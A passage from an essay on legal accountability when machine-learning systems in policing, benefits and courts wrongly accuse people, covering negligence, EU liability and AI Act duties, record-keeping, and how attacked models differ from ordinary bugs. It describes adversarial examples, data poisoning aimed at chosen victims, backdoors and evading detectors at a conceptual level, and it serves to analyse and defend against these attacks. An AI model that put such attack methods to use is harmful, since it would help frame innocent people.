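where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that checking where a photograph came from costs a police force $40 per search. Without the check, one search in 2,000 leads to the arrest of an innocent person, which causes $200,000 of harm. P × L is $100, so a force that skips the check is careless. If the check cost $150, it would not be.

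An attacker complicates the calculation because P is not fixed. If criminals learn that a force never checks its photographs, more of them may plant false ones. B can also be hard to define. A vendor that hardens its matcher against attack may make it less accurate for ordinary people, and any resulting wrongful arrests would be part of the burden of the precaution.

The plaintiff also cannot prove carelessness just by showing that an attack worked. Even the most robust models fail on some attacked images, so a careful vendor's product can fail. In 2018, Kumar and colleagues urged researchers to develop transparent benchmarks of attacks and defences. A judge could use such benchmarks to compare a vendor's product with what others had achieved.

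US courts are beginning to consider whether vendors share responsibility for their customers' decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against a company whose software screened candidates, on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent. The case did not involve an adversarial attack, and the ruling did not decide whether discrimination had occurred.

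The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue over faulty software. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect and its link to her injury, but not carelessness. Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product was defective. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to her because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm.

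The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose evidence it holds, and requires the court to presume a defect if the company does not comply. Subpostmasters had no such presumption when Fujitsu held the fault records.

It excludes much of the harm in these cases. It compensates for death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data. Psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised, and purely financial loss and discrimination do not count on their own. A woman whose benefits stopped for six weeks would probably recover nothing from the vendor unless the experience made her ill.

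An agency may be easier to sue under data-protection law. In 2019 hackers stole personal data on millions of people from Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency. One of those people sued the agency over her fear that her data would be misused. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the agency must prove its measures were appropriate. The court also held that the agency does not escape liability merely because a third party caused the damage, and that fear of misuse can qualify for compensation.

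That judgment concerned stolen data, not an attack on a model. But EU data-protection law also requires agencies to keep personal data accurate and protect its integrity. If an attacker poisoned an agency's records, a claimant could therefore argue that the agency should likewise have to prove it had protected them properly. This would suit her much better than negligence law, because she cannot see the agency's security measures.

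In the United States, public bodies and officials have immunities that private companies lack. Michigan claimants needed a state Supreme Court ruling before they could seek damages for rights violations caused by MiDAS. The Kentucky detective has so far failed to obtain immunity, but neither dispute was about whether the software was secure.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets security duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Its list includes police face searches, systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits, and AI that helps judges research or apply the law.

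The list excludes biometric software whose sole purpose is to confirm a person's claimed identity, so most of the face and voice checks that benefit offices use would not qualify as high-risk biometric systems. According to the Act's introductory text, AI for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as a high-risk law-enforcement system either.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to:

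- attacks on the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning
- attacks on pre-trained components, or model poisoning
- inputs designed to make the model err, or adversarial examples
- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

These duties fall mainly on the provider, which is usually the vendor but can also be an agency that develops its own model for use under its own name. The words "appropriate" and "where appropriate" leave a lot for technical standards and regulators to decide. Some flexibility is unavoidable because no defence stops every attack, but a vendor could argue that a weak defence was appropriate because a stronger one would have reduced accuracy too much. The reference to unauthorised third parties fits outsiders better than a corrupt official whose job lets him edit the records, though the duty concerning poisoned data would still cover his tampering.

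Breaking Article 15 can lead to a fine, but the Act gives the person harmed no right to compensation. Each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined.

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including policing and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Act's original text did not require systems already in use by public authorities to comply until August 2030. These requirements might therefore not apply to an old system until years after it wrongly flagged a claimant.

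### A right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an office bases a decision about them on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the office for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. Other laws can restrict this right, for instance to protect an investigation.

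Data-protection law already gives some people a similar right. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to learn how her personal data had been used, and that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company might instead explain how far different data would have changed the result. With such an explanation, the woman in the benefit-office example could learn that her score would have been 0.13 instead of 0.62 if no other claims had used her bank account.

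That would help her challenge the decision, because she could show that the other claims belonged to her sisters. It would help much less if an attacker had altered her file, since even an accurate explanation of the score would describe the altered file. Researchers have also shown that explanations can be made to misrepresent a model, so an explanation alone does not prove how an office reached its decision.

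### The records a court would need

To test an explanation, a court needs the material that produced the score. Kumar and his 2018 co-authors urged engineers to design learned systems with later forensic investigation in mind. Under Furman's draft note on Rule 707, judges should similarly check what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

| Record | What a court could learn from it |
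|---|---|
| Original input, and where it came from | Whether police searched the video or a forged card, and who could have altered the image |
| Model version and training data | Whether rerunning the same model gives the same answer, and whether false records affected it |
| Score, with any list of other candidates | How strong the match was and who else matched |
| Threshold at the time | Why the system acted on this person |
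| Logs of access, changes and human review | Who ran the search, edited a record or checked the result |

Suppose the benefit office has retrained its model since it stopped the woman's payments, and the new version gives her a score of 0.57. If the office kept only the new version, it could not show why it stopped the payments, because 0.57 is below the threshold of 0.6. If it kept the old version and her original record, an expert could run that version on the record. A score of 0.62 would confirm the office's account. Any other score would suggest that someone had changed the record or the model, or that the office had saved the wrong version.

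Reproducing a score does not show that the input was genuine. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, can show that a photograph has not changed since the police received it, but it will still match if a forger altered the photograph before then. The expert therefore needs to know where the photograph came from, and should compare it with other pictures taken at the same place.

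Software meant to detect adversarial examples cannot reliably replace this work. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods and defeated all of them. If a detector finds nothing, an attacker may have designed the input to pass it.

The AI Act will require some of these records. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and for police face searches the logs must cover the time of the search, the database, any input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. That list does not include the score or the threshold. The Act also forbids police from relying solely on such a match to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone.

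Vendors and agencies must keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short. In the Lipps case, Fargo's police chief took more than seven months to discover which picture the software had searched. A police force under the Act that kept its logs for only six months could delete them before anyone found such a mistake.

Keeping every record for years would leave the office holding sensitive information about many people it never accused. It could keep the full record whenever it stops a payment, refuses a claim or seeks an arrest, until the deadline for an appeal or lawsuit has passed. It could delete most other records sooner, apart from a random sample for auditors. If the record of an adverse decision is missing, a court could count that against the office, as the Product Liability Directive does with companies that fail to disclose evidence.

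## What differs for the person judged

A benefit office that keeps full records can eventually learn why its software accused an innocent woman. A programmer may have made a mistake, an attacker may have altered the data, or the model may have erred on its own. She might reasonably ask why the cause should matter to her.

### The argument that the cause does not matter

On one view, the innocent need release and repayment, and the cause of a mistake is a technical matter for the supplier. Angela Lipps would have spent just as long in jail if a software bug had produced her name. A claimant billed for $9,000 she does not owe has the same trouble paying whether the figure came from an arithmetic error, a machine-learned score or a forged record.

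Ordinary software can be as opaque as a learned model. Fujitsu held the fault records for Horizon, so subpostmasters could see no more of its workings than a suspect can see of a face matcher's. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) studied American government systems that mostly applied written rules or compared databases. In one of her examples, a woman staying temporarily with her sister applies for food stamps in Colorado, and the state's system does not classify her as homeless. She cannot tell why. A caseworker may have entered the facts wrongly, or a programmer may have excluded people who stay with relatives, contrary to the law. Applicants were also asked whether they were "beggars", a question no federal or state policy required, and her answer may have counted against her. Colorado's system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations after its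 launch in 2004.

An institution that ignores complaints can let one bug cause harm for years, and few attackers could cause as much. Horizon and Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people between them, whereas nobody has publicly documented an attacker framing an innocent person by fooling a police, court or benefits model. In these large failures, officials had years of complaints or lost appeals to learn from. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes a radiation machine whose subtle software bug led to six accidents and three deaths. A commission found that engineers and operators were so confident in the machine that they failed to recognise the problem even after several accidents.

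It would also be cruel to make the remedy depend on why the model failed. A claimant who had to prove that someone attacked the model before she could get her money back would face an even harder version of the task that defeated the subpostmasters.

This is persuasive about what an innocent person is owed, but it doesn't address how anyone finds out that she is innocent, or who else suffered the same error.

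### Where the fault lies

The repeated transfers at Dalmellington came from a script that failed to close at log-out, a fault that an expert could point to in court. Robodebt's fault was in a rule that anyone could check with a set of payslips. When someone fools a face matcher with printed spectacle frames, the fault has no single location, because the frames work only through their effect on the network, whose weights work well on ordinary faces.

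In March 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security flaws, published a note on a flaw in machine-learning classifiers. The note covers neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. According to the note, an attacker who can interact with such a network can always fool it with enough effort. Known attacks took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. The examples include the attack on face recognition with spectacle frames. CERT/CC listed no vendors because the flaw was in the algorithm itself, not in any particular product, and it knew of no specific practical solution.

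*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) examines whether such a flaw could fit into the usual system for tracking vulnerabilities. That system assigns numbers, called CVE identifiers, to publicly known flaws, and held about 140,000 by August 2020. If a scan finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server on a computer, the owner can look up that version, see that it has a numbered flaw, and install a newer one. US rules that require civilian agencies to fix all known vulnerabilities usually apply only to the numbered ones.

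Most of this procedure does not work for the flaw described in CERT/CC's note. Nobody owns gradient descent, whose basic form for neural networks dates from the late 1980s, so nobody is responsible for issuing a corrected version. Suppliers rarely disclose their algorithms, so a simple scan probably could not find the affected products. Researchers do not know which line of code to change. Security staff also rank flaws by a severity score out of 10 that reflects a reasonable worst case, but the worst case here depends on whether the algorithm is used to sort holiday photographs or steer a car. Spring and colleagues scored the flaw at the maximum of 10.0 and concluded that this was probably not a reasonable score. CERT/CC's note leaves the severity fields blank and shows a score of 0.

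Assigning vulnerability numbers to individual trained models might work better. Spring and colleagues describe a T-shirt pattern that stopped two well-known models from detecting its wearer. A warning about those models could include specific advice, such as using infrared cameras. But every released model would have at least one number for an unfixed flaw, because an attacker who knew a model's defences could get past them. A few learned systems already have numbers. Apple fixed a numbered flaw in Face ID by improving its models. According to *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020), the first exploited flaw in a learned system to enter the US database was in Proofpoint, an email filter. Researchers had copied its model and used the copy to write messages that got through.

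Some of these difficulties are smaller than they look. Spring and colleagues found that the numbering rules would not need to change, and that flaws in models would add no more than several hundred entries a year to the 20,000 already issued. The severity scores also fit medical devices poorly. Dempsey (2021) argues in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* that existing practices for disclosing and managing vulnerabilities can help with attacks on AI. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) say in *Securing AI*, a report for CSET, that such practices often shorten the time between discovering a flaw and fixing it. They also say that people who disclose flaws in models should try harder to supply a working attack, because published attacks tend to ignore obstacles such as changing light.

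A demonstrated attack would help an accused person more than a number in a vulnerability-tracking system. A general warning that any face matcher can fail gives her lawyer no reason to think that somebody fooled this one. If researchers had shown how to make one woman's photograph match another's on the product the police used, an expert would know what to look for in the picture. The tracking system would have helped the subpostmasters even less, because it covers flaws that let someone violate a security policy, and a bug that accidentally repeated a cash transfer would probably not have qualified.

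### Reproducing the error and repairing it

An engineer who follows the steps that triggered the Dalmellington bug can watch the transfer repeat. Other bugs are harder to trigger on demand. A learned model may be easier to test in this respect, although language models are less consistent than face matchers. If the police have kept the photograph and the version of the face matcher they used, the same photograph should produce the same score every time.

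Reproducing an attack is weaker evidence of an error than reproducing a bug. When Horizon recorded one £8,000 transfer as four, anyone could see that the record was wrong. When a matching system returns an innocent man's name a second time, this shows only that the software is consistent, not that the match is wrong.

Reading the source code would not settle the matter either because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, the code of a learned system shows how the model learned but not the rule it derived from the data. They also warn that audit logs, the records a program keeps of its own activity, cannot be relied on to show what the system did unless the reviewer also has the code, the inputs and the full operating environment, including any other software that could have interfered. The warning about logs applies equally to Horizon and to neural networks.

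Engineers can usually repair a bug once they have found it. Fujitsu, for example, found the cause of the year-old figures in only three days. A bad rule is even easier to remove, because the agency can stop applying it.

No patch fully repairs a model that someone has fooled with an altered input. CERT/CC recommends adversarial training and ordinary layers of security around the model, but says that the training only makes attacks harder. A poisoned model is easier to repair if the office still has clean data to retrain it on. A face matcher that confuses two similar women in a grainy picture has no complete repair either, even though nobody attacked it. In all these cases the office can switch the model off, as Rotterdam did, which protects future claimants from its errors as well as a patch would.

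### Who suffers and who gets the blame

A bug affects whoever happens to trigger it. The Dalmellington bug affected branches with outreach services, but nobody had chosen them as targets. Bad rules harm people in more predictable patterns, as do models that nobody has attacked. Income averaging hurt people with irregular earnings, and Rotterdam's model gave higher risk scores to young people and people with poor Dutch.

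An attacker can choose the victim. In experiments, researchers poisoned a model against Black women who had graduated from high school, and printed eyeglass frames let a man pass as one particular actress. A model's overall error rate therefore doesn't measure the risk to someone an attacker has targeted. If a benefit model wrongly accuses one claimant in 10,000, the average claimant has little to fear, but a woman whose former husband edits the office's records may be at much greater risk. An attacker could also pick someone who would struggle to defend herself, such as a person with a previous conviction.

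A person framed by an attacker in this way may also have no one with the same complaint to support him. One subpostmaster with an unexplained shortfall looked like a thief, but 555 with similar stories were strong evidence against Horizon. The framed person would also be giving an explanation that a guilty person might give. California's fraudsters, for example, told accomplices to blame identity thieves.

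Whatever the cause, people tend to blame the accused first. Once a bug is discovered, the supplier and the agency have nobody else to blame, but after an attack they can present themselves as victims. European data-protection law limits that excuse, as the Bulgarian tax case shows. In the United States, the attacker may also escape some of the blame. Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that fooling a model with an altered query is unlikely to count as "damage" under the main hacking statute, because the query makes the system give a wrong answer without destroying or corrupting anything.

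### Finding everyone else

Suppose a benefit office made 100,000 decisions last year, 5,000 of them against the claimant, and an official needs an hour to decide a case again. The work needed to correct the wrong decisions depends on what caused them.

Suppose a bug deducted a payment twice whenever a claimant changed banks mid-month. The office could find the 400 people affected by querying its records of bank changes, and one official could decide all their cases again in ten 40-hour weeks.

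Now suppose an intruder added false fraud findings to the data before the office trained its model. Every weight may have shifted, so the office cannot rule out any of the 100,000 decisions by looking at the claim. Deciding them all again would take 100,000 hours, or 50 years for one official working 2,000 hours a year. The office could start with the 5,000 adverse decisions, which would take that official two and a half years and cover most of the people the poisoning could have hurt.

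If the office has a clean copy of the training data and the original claims, it can train a new model and rescore those 5,000 people. Suppose 300 of them now fall below the threshold. The office should review these cases first, but it cannot assume the other 4,700 decisions were sound. An official who saw a high score from the poisoned model may have read innocent evidence as suspicious. Training often involves random choices, so some of the 300 scores might have changed even without poisoning.

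In the last version, the model is sound, but someone altered 50 of the 100,000 files before the software scored them. Running the model again gives the same scores, and no query can pick out the 50 because they look like the other files. The office has to compare each file with the original documents. If it has kept the originals for 60 per cent of cases, it can expect to find about 30 of the altered files and miss the other 20. If the attacker forged a document before the office received it, the original is false too, and the office needs evidence from elsewhere, such as an employer's records.

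The victims of real software failures are rarely as easy to identify as those in the 400-case example. Fujitsu could trace the repeated transfers, but no single query could find the victims of every Horizon bug.

A model that was unfair from the start can be harder to correct than a poisoned one, because after poisoning a clean version may exist for comparison. There was never a correct version of the Rotterdam model, so nobody can say what score a migrant mother there should have received.

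### What government adds to an error

A shop's software can make similar mistakes, but the customer can usually go elsewhere. A government office can take a person's wages or have her arrested. Citron describes a federal system for finding parents who owed child support. It wrongly identified some people, who were not notified before they lost wages and their credit was damaged.

Official errors also carry a stigma. Citron cites a report that errors in matching names to the "No Fly" list were mislabelling about 1,500 airline travellers a week as terrorists, and that these travellers had no assured way to clear themselves. And official decisions tend to become final. Many people in Michigan missed their chance to appeal because they had never received proper notice, and a subpostmaster's conviction stood until a court or parliament quashed it.

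In return for their powers, agencies owe people notice of a decision, reasons for it and a chance to be heard. Citron argues that automation weakens all three. Some systems kept no record of the facts and rules behind a decision, so the notices they sent gave little explanation. Officials at hearings may also have automation bias, a tendency to trust a computer even when other evidence contradicts it. Citron proposes warning officials that automated systems make mistakes, and requiring them to explain in detail how far they relied on one.

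Citron also wants people to have expert help when they need it to challenge a system. American courts decide how much procedure a person is owed by weighing that person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the government's costs. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to examine the software behind a $3,000 benefit decision. A court considering only that case would refuse to provide the expert. But if the expert finds a bug that would otherwise cause 400 errors of that size, fixing it protects $1.2 million in benefits at almost no further cost. Citron therefore argues that courts should count the benefit to all future cases.

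Her argument would also support paying an expert to look for poisoning, which can affect thousands of people. It is much weaker when someone has doctored a single file. The expert might clear one claimant and expose one method of attack, but would find nothing to correct in the other files. A court that weighed costs like this could refuse an expert to a person who had no other way to prove the attack.

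Tests have a similar limit. Citron recommends that independent policy experts invent cases with known correct outcomes, and that agencies run them through a system before launch and after every change of policy. Including one seasonal worker would have exposed the problem with averaging. But such tests can't check a fraud score, because nobody knows the correct score for an invented claimant, and they would find a backdoor only if a case happened to include the trigger.

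Kroll and colleagues propose a standard they call procedural regularity, under which an office announces its rules and applies them consistently. They want engineers to design systems from the start to produce evidence that reviewers can later use to check this. Such evidence would help a woman who suspects that an official singled her out on a whim. It could also expose an insider who swapped the announced model for another. But an office can meet the standard and still be fooled by a doctored photograph, because its software processes that photograph the same way as any other. The standard also permits a bad rule that is applied consistently, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge.

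Courts and public offices also deal with many people who have a reason to cheat. A litigant gains when the other side's argument disappears from a summary, and a thief gains when police look for someone else. The person judged may therefore face evidence that an opponent prepared and an official accepted in good faith.

### Which differences survive

The table compares an ordinary bug with an attacked model and classifies each difference. "Learned models" in the last column means the difference also appears without an attack.

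| Question | Ordinary bug | Attacked model | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the fault? | In the code | In false data or inputs, combined with learned weights | Learned models |
| Can an expert reproduce it? | Often, and the error is then visible | Often, but the repeat may look correct | Degree |
| Can engineers repair it? | Usually, once they find it | Only partly, unless clean retraining is possible | Learned models |
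| Whom does it strike? | Whoever meets the trigger | Possibly someone the attacker chose | Attacks |
| Who gets the blame? | The accused, then the supplier and agency | The accused, then perhaps the attacker | Degree |
| Can the agency find past victims? | Yes, if the trigger left a trace | Perhaps after poisoning; only from originals or outside evidence after altered inputs | Degree for poisoning, attacks for altered inputs |

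The two differences specific to attacks also arise without learned models. People forged documents to incriminate others long before computers, and a false payslip could have misled Robodebt's officials. A forger has more options against a learned model, because an alteration can change the model's output without looking suspicious to a person.

These differences limit the argument that the cause does not matter. If the Post Office had listened to subpostmasters and opened the fault records, it could have discovered that Horizon was creating false shortfalls. An equally open-minded investigator of a face matcher could read the logs, repeat the search and find nothing wrong, even though someone had planted the photograph. To discover this, the investigator would also have to ask where the picture came from and who had a reason to supply it.

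Some people can clear themselves without knowing what went wrong with the software. Bank records freed Lipps, time cards showed that Jalil Richardson had been at work, and payslips could disprove a robodebt. But someone who spent the evening at home alone may have no such record. She has to challenge the match itself, and her lawyer needs some idea of what caused the error to know whether to ask for the fault records, the training data or the original photograph.
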